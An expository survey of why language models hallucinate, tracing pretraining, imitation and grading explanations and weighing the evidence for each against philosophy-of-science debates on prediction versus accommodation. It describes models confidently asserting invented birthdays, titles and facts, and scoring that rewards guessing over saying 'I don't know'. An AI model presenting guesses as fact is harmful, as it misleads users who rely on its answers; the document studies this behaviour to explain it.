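# Training-Incentive Explanations of Language Model Hallucination and When Each Appeared

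## What hallucination is, and what makes an explanation predictive

In research on language models, a hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. A language model is a program that generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers build it by fitting a neural network to a large body of text and then adjusting the network in further training. Chatbots built on these models give invented dates, citations and biographical details as fluently as correct ones.

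Three explanations trace this behavior to the way developers train or score the models. The pretraining account attributes it to fitting the model to text, the imitation account to training on answers the model does not know, and the grading account to scoring that gives no credit for "I don't know". Proponents of each explanation may have stated it before the evidence that now supports it, or shaped it to fit behavior they had already seen. Deciding which happened depends on what counts as hallucination, how training proceeds, and when fitting the facts counts as support for a theory, which philosophers of science have long disputed.

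### A birthday the model does not know

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly released model with about 600 billion parameters, for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai. The prompt told the model to reply with a day and month only if it knew. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

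The answers meet every part of the definition. The dates are plausible, since each is a real day of the year, but they are false, and the model stated them as fact even though the prompt allowed it not to answer. A model that had learned one wrong date from its training text would tend to repeat it, so three different dates suggest that the model had no particular date to report and produced something in the form of a date. Researchers use this kind of inconsistency to detect hallucinations. Copying mistakes from the training text is a separate source of error, which Kalai and colleagues classify as "garbage in, garbage out".

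Longer answers go wrong in the same way. When the same researchers asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, each gave a different title, university and year (2002, 2005 and 2007). All the titles and years were wrong, and the correct year was 2001.

A misspelled greeting is an error but not a hallucination, because it asserts nothing false. Many authors also separate intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the user's prompt, from extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or the outside world. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. This error is intrinsic because the word in the prompt has only one D. Giving the wrong date for a person's birthday is extrinsic when the prompt doesn't include the correct date.

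A rival definition counts as hallucination any output that isn't grounded in the training data or the prompt. Unlike the definition by falsehood, it excludes false claims that the model copied faithfully from its training data, and it includes guesses that happen to be true. For example, a model that guesses a birthday will be right about 1 time in 365. The definition by falsehood doesn't count that correct guess, even though the model produced it the same way it produces wrong dates. A hallucination rate based on falsehood therefore measures how often guessing fails, and can understate how often the model guesses.

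### Calibration and abstention

Calibration is agreement between the probabilities a model assigns and the observed frequencies. Suppose a model answers 200 questions, assigning a probability of 0.9 to 100 of its answers and 0.2 to the other 100. The model is calibrated if about 90 answers in the first group and about 20 in the second are right. If it assigned 0.9 to all 200 answers and got the same 110 right, it would be overconfident, because its accuracy would be 55 percent.

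A model can be calibrated while knowing very little. Kalai and colleagues use the statistician's comparison with a weather forecaster, who is calibrated if events forecast with a given probability happen at about that rate. Where it rains on 30 percent of days, a forecaster who announces "30 percent" every morning is calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone predict which days will be rainy. Calibration also doesn't prevent hallucination. If the calibrated model in the example answers every question, it makes 90 false statements, with 10 among the answers at 0.9 confidence and 80 among those at 0.2.

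Abstention is a response that declines to answer, such as "I don't know". If the same model abstains whenever its probability is below one half, it answers 100 questions and gets 90 right and 10 wrong. This reduces its false answers from 90 to 10, but it also gives 20 fewer correct answers. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a false answer is than an abstention, which a scoring rule can specify but the model's probabilities cannot. Binary grading gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a false answer and an abstention score the same.

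Real models show some of this. In 2023 OpenAI published calibration plots for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint. The model's stated probabilities were close to its observed accuracy before reinforcement learning and matched it less well afterward. The questions were multiple choice with four options, so the plots are only indirect evidence about a request for a birthday, where the model has to produce the candidate answers as well as weigh them.

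### Where in training the three accounts place the cause

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a large text corpus. Developers train it by maximum likelihood, which means looking for the model that gives the training text the highest probability. This is the same as minimizing cross-entropy loss, the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss before averaging, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.61. The result is the base model. According to the pretraining account, this procedure causes hallucination, producing falsehoods even when all the training text is true.

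In supervised fine-tuning, developers keep the maximum-likelihood objective but train the model on example answers written by people or other models. According to the imitation account, the harm comes from examples containing information the model does not know, because they teach it to make answers up.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own responses. Each response receives a reward, and training makes responses with higher rewards more likely. The reward may come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as a comparison with an answer key.

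Evaluation and model selection come last, and developers don't adjust the network at this stage. They score candidate versions on benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule), keep the versions that do well, and reuse the training recipes behind them. A scoring rule can therefore shape the models that reach the public without being part of a loss function. According to the grading account, hallucination comes from reinforcement learning and selection together, because developers optimize models for binary grading and also use it to choose among them.

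Kalai and colleagues divide training more coarsely, into pretraining and post-training (everything after the base model), and defend one explanation of hallucination for each stage. They argue that pretraining explains why base models hallucinate, and that grading explains why hallucination survives post-training, which often aims to remove it. Because these accounts explain different things, evidence for one need not count against the other. Post-training reduces some falsehoods, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, but may preserve or worsen others.

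### Prediction, accommodation and use-novelty

Philosophers of science distinguish between accommodating data and predicting them. In *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, Dellsén (2025) says that a hypothesis accommodates data if its author designed it to fit them, and predicts data if it fits them without having been designed to. A prediction in this sense does not have to be about the future.

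Under the older, temporal criterion, a fact is novel for a theory if nobody knew it when the theory appeared. The usual reference is Imre Lakatos's 1970 essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*. Lakatos held that a new theory supersedes an old one only if, among other things, it predicts novel, "hitherto unexpected" facts and some of these predictions succeed. Another white swan is not a novel fact for someone who already believes that swans are white. But the essay is less strict about dates than its reputation suggests. Lakatos defined novel facts as those that the earlier theory makes improbable or forbids, and he extended "prediction" in a footnote to include "postdiction", the derivation of what has already happened. *On Novel Facts*, a later essay on the debate, notes that he also let old facts count if a research program explained them in a new way.

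Mercury's orbit is the standard problem for a purely temporal rule. Astronomers knew long before Einstein that the point of the orbit nearest the sun shifts slightly more than Newtonian physics predicts. General relativity gives the right figure, and physicists regard this as strong support for the theory. Under a purely temporal rule, it would count as no support, because the shift was already known.

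Elie Zahar proposed in 1973 that a fact is novel if it lay outside "the problem-situation which governed the construction of the hypothesis". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) points out that his treatment of Mercury rests on a different idea, which later writers call use-novelty. Evidence is use-novel for a theory if nobody built the theory to fit it, even if the evidence was old and part of the problem the theory addressed. Hallucination is part of the problem-situation for anyone trying to explain it, so on Zahar's wording almost nothing about it could be novel. Findings about when and how often it happens can still be use-novel.

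Worrall (2006), in *Theory-Confirmation and History*, calls the time-order of theory and evidence "a complete historical irrelevance". His concern with accommodation is that evidence can be used to set the adjustable part of a theory. A creationist who believes that God made the world in 4004 BC can absorb the fossil record by adding that God put bone-like objects in the rocks. The amended theory entails the fossils only because the creationist used the fossils to decide what to add. A physicist can legitimately do the same with the wave theory of light, which does not specify the wavelength of sodium light. The physicist measures the fringes that the light makes after passing through two slits and calculates the wavelength from them. Given that light is a wave, the fringes are excellent evidence for that wavelength, but on Worrall's view, when used this way, they are no evidence that light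 is a wave.

Alan Musgrave raised an obvious objection in *Logical versus historical theories of confirmation* (1974). Two scientists may reach the same theory by different routes, one of them using a fact that the other never looked at. That fact would then support the theory for one scientist but not for the other. Worrall's mature position, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, avoids this problem by making support depend on whether the theory's construction needed the fact, regardless of what the theorist had in mind. Readers can check that by reading the derivation, which is much easier than guessing at the theorist's thoughts.

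*Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (Hitchcock and Sober, 2004) argues that accommodation can deserve less credit than prediction because of the risk of overfitting. Data contain noise, and a theory that follows them too closely fits the noise along with the pattern. A standard correction, the Akaike information criterion, takes the logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting version of a model gives to the data and subtracts the number of adjustable parameters. Five extra parameters that raise the logarithm by three therefore lower the model's score by two. Someone who has all the data can overfit all of it, while someone who worked from part of the data and then forecast the rest correctly has given evidence that they did not overfit. On Hitchcock and Sober's hypothesis, accommodation is defective only when the method used fails to guard against overfitting,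 and if two people propose the identical theory, it makes no difference which of them had seen the data.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Lipton gives prediction more weight than accommodation because fitting a theory to known data invites fudging. Chemists once held that burning substances give off a material called phlogiston. When some substances were found to gain weight as they burned, defenders of the theory proposed that phlogiston had negative weight. This patch fitted the data but conflicted with accepted beliefs about matter. Theorists are poor judges of how natural their own patches are, so it helps others to know when a theory was patched to fit the data.

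The opposing view is that support depends only on the logical relation between theory and evidence. John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He thought that a hypothesis proposed in advance usually has independent reasons behind it, and that people wrongly credit prediction for the support those reasons provide. Colin Howson gave a counterexample to the claim that accommodated evidence never supports a theory. Suppose someone draws a ticket from an urn a thousand times, putting it back each time, and 300 of the draws are black. The hypothesis that about 30 percent of the tickets are black is based on those draws, yet they support it very well.

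Dellsén goes further and argues that accommodation has an advantage. Researchers who already hold a hypothesis have a motive to make new data fit it, while data that existed before the hypothesis are free of that suspicion. This concern has some force in a field where the people who propose an explanation often run the first experiment on it, and it is a reason to value replication by others.

The two camps disagree less than this suggests. Few philosophers now hold that prediction is better in itself. Many accept the weaker claim that successful prediction is a sign of something else worth having, such as a reliable method or the absence of fudging, and the critics mostly leave room for this claim. Such a sign matters most when one cannot inspect the thing directly. If an explanation of hallucination is a formula with few adjustable parts, a reader can check it for fudging directly, and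 its history adds little. A verbal explanation, such as "models learn to guess", is easy to reinterpret to fit whatever experimenters find, so it helps a great deal to know what results the people who proposed it had already seen.

### Four dates for each account

The history of each account comes down to four dates:

1. when someone first reported the behavior that the account explains;
2. when someone first stated the account, that is, wrote that this cause produces this behavior;
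3. when someone made it precise enough for others to derive a definite consequence from it;
4. when someone first tested it by intervention, changing the suspected cause and measuring hallucination before and after, or with and without the change.

The fourth date requires an intervention because comparisons between existing models rarely isolate a cause. For example, the GPT-4 plots show that calibration was worse after reinforcement learning, but that stage changed many things at once, and the plots don't show which change was responsible.

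If a finding came after an account was stated, the author cannot have used it, so it is automatically use-novel. If the finding came earlier, it may or may not be use-novel, and we have to check whether the argument needed it. Because authors revise their accounts, a finding that postdates the original statement may predate the version that explains it, so we have to compare the finding's date with that version's. For papers that circulate before formal publication, we use the date of the first public version.

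A theorem can come early or late in this sequence. A mathematician may derive a lower bound on a model's errors before anyone has counted them or many years after they are well known, and the proof is equally valid either way. But a mathematician who already knows the result can adjust the assumptions until they produce it, so a theorem can accommodate known facts through its premises. No proof shows that real models satisfy those premises, which is why the fourth date is needed as well as the third. A late theorem can also have consequences that nobody was aiming for, such as a numerical relation between the rate of hallucination and something countable in the training text. If nobody had measured that relation when the theorem appeared, a later measurement that agrees with it is a successful prediction by both the temporal standard and Worrall's.

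An explanation can accommodate one finding and predict another. In Worrall's example, a physicist uses the two-slit fringes to fix the wavelength of sodium light, then calculates what the same light will do at a single slit. The theory accommodates the first pattern and predicts the second. Similarly, an explanation that someone devised to account for chatbots inventing birthdays accommodates the invented birthdays. Suppose it also implies that removing a certain kind of example from the fine-tuning data will lower the rate of invention. If an experimenter later removes those examples and the rate falls, the explanation has predicted the fall, even though hallucination was already common knowledge when the explanation was devised.

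## 2015 to 2021: likelihood training is blamed for fabricated text

Neural networks fabricated text well before large chatbots came into wide use. The networks of the 2010s mostly did one job each, such as translating a sentence, captioning a photograph, turning a table into prose or summarizing an article. A reader could check the output against the input, and in this literature "hallucination" usually means content that the input does not support, even if it is true. Most of these networks were trained by maximum likelihood, and between 2015 and 2021 researchers gave three reasons for blaming that objective.

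### First reports of fabricated output

The word "hallucination" was in use for machine translation by June 2017. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, tested systems on text whose subject and style differed from the training data. Given a German film subtitle meaning "Look around you", a neural system trained on IT texts produced "Switches to paused", and another produced "Take heed of your own souls". The older statistical systems failed visibly, leaving German words in the output ("Schaue by dich around"). The neural output was often fluent but unrelated to the source, so Koehn and Knowles worried that it would mislead people who use translation to get the gist of a document.

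*Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018), which later authors cite as Lee et al., described a method for provoking hallucinated translations. According to *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023), translation systems rarely hallucinate on clean text, so the 2018 researchers altered source sentences slightly and looked for translations that became much worse. A count obtained this way shows how easily an experimenter can provoke hallucinations, but it is a poor guide to how often users encounter them.

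Researchers made similar complaints about data-to-text generation, in which a network writes a document from database records. Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017), in *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, found the output fluent but, on some measures, worse than text produced by filling in a template. Tian and colleagues (2019), in *Sticking to the Facts*, called the problem hallucination and attributed it to wrong correlations the network learns from its training data.

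*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) measured how often captioning models named absent objects when given ordinary photographs. It looked for 80 kinds of object in the models' captions and checked each mention against labels and human captions for the same photograph. Depending on the model, 7.4 to 17.7 percent of captions named an object that wasn't there. One model's caption for a photograph of a woman talking on a cell phone included a nonexistent bench. That caption scored 0.87 on CIDEr, a standard measure of similarity to human captions, while another caption without the bench scored 0.54.

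Summarization was much worse. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had three annotators read four systems' one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. Depending on the system, 73.1 to 79.3 percent of the summaries contained at least one word that all three annotators marked as unsupported by the article. In one summary, "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" was the new mayor of London, but the article was about Zac Goldsmith winning the Conservative nomination. Material from outside the article could still be true, but Maynez and colleagues report that over 90 percent of it was wrong.

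### Exposure bias

The oldest of the three explanations predates all these reports. In June 2015, Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues pointed out a mismatch between how networks learn to write and how they then write, in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*. That November, Ranzato and colleagues called this mismatch exposure bias in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*.

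In maximum-likelihood training, the network predicts each word from the correct words before it. If it gets the third word wrong, the training procedure records the loss but still supplies the correct third word for predicting the fourth. When the network generates text, it predicts each word from the words it has already produced, including any mistakes. If it gets 2 percent of words wrong, the chance of at least one mistake in a 20-word sentence is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 percent. After that mistake, the network is continuing a kind of sentence it never saw in training, so its error rate may rise above 2 percent.

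Bengio and colleagues proposed a gradual fix, in which the network trains increasingly on its own previous words instead of the correct ones. They were concerned with errors in general, and their method helped win a 2015 image-captioning competition. Ranzato and colleagues trained the network on whole sequences it had generated, so that training matched the conditions in which it would later be used.

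Five years later, Wang and Sennrich (2020) linked exposure bias to hallucination in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*. They reasoned that a translation network trained only on correct prefixes may rely too heavily on the preceding words and too little on the source sentence. One wrong word at the start could then lead to a fluent sentence unrelated to the source. They were building on Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019), whose *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation* had identified hallucination as a key reason why neural translation does badly in unfamiliar domains. At the time, researchers disagreed about whether exposure bias mattered much in practice.

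To test the idea, Wang and Sennrich trained German-to-English systems by maximum likelihood on medical text and then continued with a method called Minimum Risk Training. The system generates several candidate translations of each sentence (four in this experiment), and training minimizes the expected loss

Σ P(candidate | source) × Δ(candidate, reference),

where Δ is larger the less wording a candidate shares with the human translation. The system now learns from sentences of its own, which removes the mismatch. Native speakers of German judged 500 translations per system from unfamiliar domains, which were IT, law, the Koran and film subtitles. They counted a translation as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but unrelated in content to the source.

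Minimum Risk Training reduced the share of hallucinations from 35 to 29 percent. In a second pair of systems, which used label smoothing to keep the network from becoming too certain, the share fell from 33 to 26 percent. Before the extra training, one system had turned a verse about those who deny the truth into "Do not drive or use machines", a phrase typical of medicine leaflets.

To examine the mechanism directly, the researchers also compared the probabilities a system gave to each word of the correct translation and of a random medical sentence of the same length. The maximum-likelihood system gave clearly higher probability to the correct translation only for the first few words. After that, the random sentence was about as probable, so there was almost no penalty for continuing a translation that had begun wrongly. Minimum Risk Training widened the gap at later words.

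This also explains why translation systems can produce worse results when they search harder for a probable translation. A wider search keeps more candidates through the opening words, including hallucinations that later become more probable than the good translations. When Wang and Sennrich raised the number of candidates kept from 1 to 50, hallucinations rose from 27 to 39 percent in the maximum-likelihood system with label smoothing, and from 24 to 32 percent after Minimum Risk Training.

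Exposure bias is probably a contributing cause of these hallucinations, but not the main one. Minimum Risk Training reduced them by at most about a fifth in relative terms. Domain made far more difference, since the maximum-likelihood systems hallucinated only 1 to 2 percent of the time on medical text despite having the same exposure bias. The reduction also may not be due only to less exposure bias, because Minimum Risk Training changes the training prefixes and also replaces likelihood with a score for whole sentences.

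The choice of training score can matter a good deal. Rohrbach and colleagues compared five captioning models trained by maximum likelihood with versions trained by reinforcement learning to raise the CIDEr score. The reinforcement-learning versions also learned from their own output, which should have removed exposure bias. Yet the share of captions naming an absent object rose in three of the five, in one case from 8.4 to 13.6 percent, and fell in only one. The researchers suspected that CIDEr does not penalize invented objects enough.

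The order of events favors the exposure bias hypothesis. It appeared two years before Koehn and Knowles described hallucinated translations, so it can't have been shaped to fit them. The 2020 version, which adds over-reliance on earlier words, was shaped to fit the known link between hallucination and unfamiliar domains. But constructing the hypothesis did not require the result of the Minimum Risk Training experiment, so that result is use-novel, even though both appeared in the same paper.

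### Log loss and unsupported references

Exposure bias would be a problem even if every training example were perfect, but another explanation blames the many examples that are flawed. In *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, Kang and Hashimoto (2020) examined 300 headlines from Gigaword, a dataset for training networks to write a headline from the opening of a news article. They judged that 35 percent of the headlines contained facts missing from the article's opening. For example, one opening reports that Microsoft is unveiling a new operating system, and the headline says that the upgrade becomes available on "Thursday", although the opening doesn't mention a day.

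Log loss, another name for cross-entropy loss, heavily penalizes a network that gives such titles almost no probability. If the network gave a reference probability *p*, the loss is −ln *p*, which grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. Suppose that among articles of a certain kind, 99 in 100 have a title that the text supports and one has a title that adds an unsupported detail, and nothing in an article shows which kind it has. For simplicity, suppose also that there is only one possible title of each kind. The average loss then depends on the probability the network gives the unsupported title, as follows.

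| Probability given to the unsupported title | Loss when the supported title appears | Loss when the unsupported title appears | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 4.61 | 0.056 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 13.82 | 0.138 |
| 0 | 0 | infinite | infinite |

The network in the first row adds an unsupported detail to one title in a hundred. The network in the second row almost never does, and its average loss is about two and a half times as high. The network that never adds one has infinite loss. Average loss is lowest when a network adds unsupported details exactly as often as the training titles do. By contrast, total variation distance, which measures how well an ideal judge could tell the network's titles from the real ones, can never exceed 1. In this example it is only 0.01 for the network that never adds the detail.

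The person who wrote "Thursday" in a title presumably knew the day. A network that has learned to put weekdays in titles will also do so when it has no information about the day, so the weekday it writes may be wrong.

Kang and Hashimoto found signs of this pressure in a trained network. The average loss was 34.3 on titles that needed new facts and 20.5 on titles that followed from the article. Among titles with a loss above 40, more than 80 percent needed new facts. Their remedy, loss truncation, uses this pattern. The network first trains normally on all the data so that it learns to write fluently. The procedure then keeps a running estimate of the distribution of losses over recent examples and ignores those with the highest losses, the top 60 percent in the Gigaword experiment. If unsupported titles make up 35 percent of the data, the procedure must also discard supported titles amounting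 to at least 25 percent of the data.

Crowd workers then rated how much of the information in each title was in the article. Titles from the truncated network averaged 3.79, compared with 3.51 for the best result from an ordinary network and 3.63 for the human titles. This comparison favors the new loss because the researchers also generated many titles from the truncated network and sampled from the 10% with the lowest log loss, while the ordinary networks used other ways of picking probable titles. The experiment shows that combining truncation with this selection step works, but not how much of the gain in accuracy comes from truncation.

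The evidence about the data itself is stronger. In the BBC study, 76.9 percent of the journalists' summaries contained material unsupported by the article, about the same share as for the systems' summaries. Maynez and colleagues presumed that the journalists' additions were true. The systems had evidently learned to add outside material as often as journalists do, but without the journalists' background knowledge. Maynez and colleagues, too, pointed out that maximizing the likelihood of the reference summary does not necessarily reward a system for being faithful to the article.

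Changing the training data seems to change how often models fabricate text. *FEQA* (2020), a paper on measuring faithfulness, reports that two systems trained on the BBC summaries made faithfulness errors in more than half their sentences. Systems trained on news summaries from CNN and the *Daily Mail* were much more faithful, though those summaries stay closer to the article's wording, which makes the task easier. *Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding* (2020) reports that existing models invented fewer facts when trained on a cleaned and enlarged corpus.

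In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) added noise to the training data of translation systems. Specific patterns of noise produced specific kinds of hallucination, including translations unrelated to the source text and translations that repeat themselves. They also found that hallucinations become more common when developers train one system on another's translations.

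These experiments show that bad references can cause hallucination, but not that log loss is to blame, because a network trained with some other loss might copy bad references too. Bad references are also not the whole cause. Two of the BBC systems had the same basic architecture and learned from the same summaries, but one started from a network pretrained on a large body of text. The pretrained system produced unsupported content in 73.1 percent of summaries, compared with 79.3 percent for the other, and more of its additions were true. Kalai and colleagues later argued that even error-free training text leads to falsehoods.

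Kang and Hashimoto developed the log-loss account of hallucination to explain unfaithful output that others had already reported, using a weakness of log loss that was already well known. They cite the high losses on unsupported titles to justify which examples they drop, so those losses cannot count as independent evidence for the remedy. The factuality ratings can count as independent evidence, subject to the reservation about how the researchers picked the titles. The noise experiments of Raunak and colleagues came a year later, from a different team studying a different task, and the log-loss account was not based on them.

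### Imitative falsehoods and TruthfulQA

By 2021 the focus was on general language models such as OpenAI's GPT-3, which answer questions with no source document to check against. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) distinguished two reasons why such a model might say something false. When asked for 1241 × 123, GPT-3 answered 14812 instead of 152643 because it had not learned multiplication well enough from its training text. But when GPT-3 said that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, it had arguably learned its training text very well, because people often write that. Lin and colleagues call this kind of answer an imitative falsehood, a false statement with high likelihood under the training distribution.

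This distinction can be tested because larger models fit their training text better. They should therefore make fewer mistakes of the multiplication kind but repeat more popular errors. Truthfulness on questions about popular errors should then fall as models grow, a pattern called inverse scaling, although larger models did better on most other language tasks.

Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions on which some people hold false beliefs, in 38 categories including health, law and conspiracies. They tested models of several sizes from four families, with no examples from the benchmark in the prompt, and judged the answers by hand without knowing which model produced them. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "I have no comment" counted. A person with internet access gave truthful answers to 94 percent of a sample of the questions. The best model, the largest GPT-3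 with a prompt instructing it to be careful, was truthful 58 percent of the time.

With the standard prompt, larger GPT-3 models were less truthful. The truth score in the last two columns is an average over questions, and an answer can earn partial credit.

| GPT-3 parameters | Truthful | Truthful and informative | Truth score, all questions | Truth score, unfiltered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
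| 350 million | 37.0% | 14.2% | 0.330 | 0.378 |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 19.3% | 0.309 | 0.316 |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 19.3% | 0.236 | 0.258 |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 18.2% | 0.209 | 0.284 |

The third column shows that answers that were both true and informative became slightly more common between the smallest model and the largest. Answers that were true but uninformative fell from 22.8 percent to 2.2 percent. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest model answered, "You smash a mirror." Truthfulness therefore declined because larger models made claims where smaller ones had said nothing of substance. This still fits the explanation, since those claims were often popular errors, but it is weaker evidence than a drop in true and informative answers would have been.

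A multiple-choice version prevents this by comparing the probabilities a model gives to fixed true and false answers. Larger models also did worse on this version. In the GPT-Neo/J family, an openly available relative of GPT-3, the largest model was 12 percent less truthful than the smallest. But no model did significantly better than random guessing.

The choice of questions raises a further doubt. Lin and colleagues tested their first questions on the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 and removed those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They did not do the same with smaller models. This lowers the largest model's score relative to the others, and would produce some inverse scaling even if imitation played no part. The researchers did not filter the other 380 questions, labeled unfiltered in the table, but they wrote them using what they had learned from the first batch.

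On the unfiltered questions, the largest GPT-3 scored slightly higher than the next largest, 0.284 against 0.258. Judging from the scores for the full set, it did clearly worse on the filtered questions, at roughly 0.14 against 0.22. The selection of questions therefore seems to explain the last step of the decline but not the rest, since the largest model still scored well below the smallest on the unfiltered questions. The GPT-Neo/J models also became less truthful with size, although the researchers had not selected questions against them.

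Two further checks support the imitation explanation. The researchers changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, for example by asking where chocolate chip cookies, rather than fortune cookies, originated. Larger models did better on these questions, so the form of the original questions did not cause their errors. The researchers also paraphrased the original questions, and the scores hardly changed.

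The largest GPT-3's low score on the filtered questions is not evidence for the explanation, because the researchers used that model's mistakes to choose the questions. The decline in GPT-Neo/J is closer to a successful prediction, since the explanation implies it and those models were not used directly to build the test. It is still not fully independent evidence, because GPT-Neo/J resembles GPT-3 and was trained on similar text. The argument for inverse scaling and the first measurements of it also appeared together, so their dates can't show which came first.

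In an appendix added after the first release, Lin and colleagues report multiple-choice results for newer models from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. Unlike in earlier models, truthfulness rose with size again at the largest sizes, though slowly. A straight-line extrapolation for OpenAI's InstructGPT predicted a score of only 48 percent at 10²⁰ parameters, compared with 95 percent for people. The researchers warned against relying on a trend with three data points per model.

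These newer models differed from GPT-3 in more than size. OpenAI had fine-tuned InstructGPT on human preferences, and Anthropic had trained its model to behave as if it always had a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers. Without that training, Anthropic's model showed inverse scaling like the original GPT-3. This favors a narrower claim, that larger models repeat popular errors more often when they are trained only to imitate web text. The original paper had already suggested that fine-tuning on other objectives was a more promising way to improve truthfulness than increasing size alone. DeepMind's Gopher is harder to interpret because its developers had filtered its pretraining text more heavily for high-quality and scientific sources. If that filtering removed popular errors, the improvement would fit the imitation explanation, but the comparison does not separate the effect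 of filtering from that of size.

Imitation of popular errors also does not explain the kind of error that the word "hallucination" now most often brings to mind, such as a made-up birthday for Adam Kalai, because there is no widespread belief about his birthday for a model to copy.

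## 2021 to 2023: the claim that imitation teaches models to guess

When a model invents a birthday, it gives a specific date although its training text favors no date over any other. Between October 2021 and April 2023, several researchers developed the imitation account of this behavior. They argued that people usually know the facts they write about, so a model that imitates their writing learns to sound knowledgeable whether or not it has the facts. A team at DeepMind worked out the mathematics for models that choose actions, and Leo Gao applied the same reasoning to hallucination. John Schulman of OpenAI then extended it to fine-tuning, and Yoav Goldberg set out Schulman's claim in writing.

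### Acting without the expert's information

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, asked whether a model that has learned to predict an expert's choices can take the expert's place. Their smallest example has two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. The model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records leave out what the expert knew beforehand.

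The model works perfectly as a predictor. It gives each box a probability of one half until the expert opens one, and then it predicts a prize with certainty, which is correct because this expert never errs. When the model chooses a box itself, it picks at random and still predicts a prize with certainty, although the real chance is one half. It treats its own pick as if the expert had made it. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion and credit earlier work with first pointing it out.

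In symbols, let θ be the location of the prize and *a* the box that someone opens. If the expert opened it, the choice is evidence about the location, and Bayes' rule gives

P(θ | a) ∝ P(a | θ) × P(θ).

If the model opened it without knowing θ, the choice is no evidence about θ. The factor P(a | θ) must therefore be removed, leaving P(θ), the probabilities from before the choice. Ortega and colleagues write such a choice as do(a), the standard notation for an intervention in causal inference.

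Ortega and colleagues also simulated a longer game with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. The expert plays the best machine 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. A model imitating this expert begins by giving each machine a 20 percent chance of being the best. Suppose it plays machine 3 and loses. If it treats the play as the expert's, its estimate for machine 3 rises from 20 to 60 percent, and the loss lowers it only to 33 percent, so the model rates machine 3 more highly than it did before playing. If it treats the play as its own, the loss lowers the estimate from 20 to about 8 percent. They show three games of twenty rounds for each method. Models that treated their own plays as evidence settled on a wrong machine in two of the three games, while models that did not were mostly playing the best machine by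 the end of all three.

Language models can make the same mistake, because they predict the next word from both their own earlier text and the user's. Suppose a model has picked 3 July at random as Adam Kalai's birthday, and the user asks whether the birthday falls in the second half of the year. A model that reads its own sentence as if a knowledgeable person had written it will answer yes with near certainty. Because the date was picked at random, the probability should be 184/365, or about 50 percent.

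Self-delusion resembles exposure bias in that both begin when a network continues its own output. But exposure bias comes from imperfect learning, whereas self-delusion would affect even a model that predicted the expert perfectly, and training on more records of the same kind would not remove it. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the context reveals most of what the expert knew, and large when it is uninformative or ambiguous.

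Their remedy is to train the model on its own choices while an expert who knows θ shows, at each step, what the right choice would have been. This stops the model from treating its guesses as evidence, but not from guessing. With two closed boxes and no information, picking one at random is a good policy. Ortega and colleagues recommend a version of this policy called Thompson sampling, in which the model draws a possible value of θ and acts as the expert would if that value were true. This is a sensible way to explore in the slot machine game, because the model can use the next payout to correct a bad guess, but a random date is no use to a person who asks for a birthday.

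### A better-informed demonstrator

*Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* (Gao, 2021) treated this guessing step as the fault. The post was on the forum LessWrong by 11 December 2021, when a comment elsewhere linked to it. Behavior cloning means training a model to maximize the likelihood of demonstrations by human experts, which includes supervised fine-tuning on human answers. Gao considers prompting GPT-3 to be behavior cloning on a larger scale, because the web text GPT-3 was trained on also records what people did with knowledge the model may lack.

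Let *x* be what the demonstrator says and *h* a fact that the demonstrator knows and the model doesn't. The model sees only the statements, so the best it can do is to match their overall distribution:

P(x) = Σ P(x | h) × P(h), summed over all possible values of h.

We can read the right-hand side as a procedure that draws a value of *h* according to how likely the model takes it to be, then produces a statement as a person who had observed that value would. Drawing *x* directly from P(x) gives the same distribution of statements. An ideal imitator therefore behaves as if it had made up the missing fact and then treated it as something it had observed, whatever calculation the network performs.

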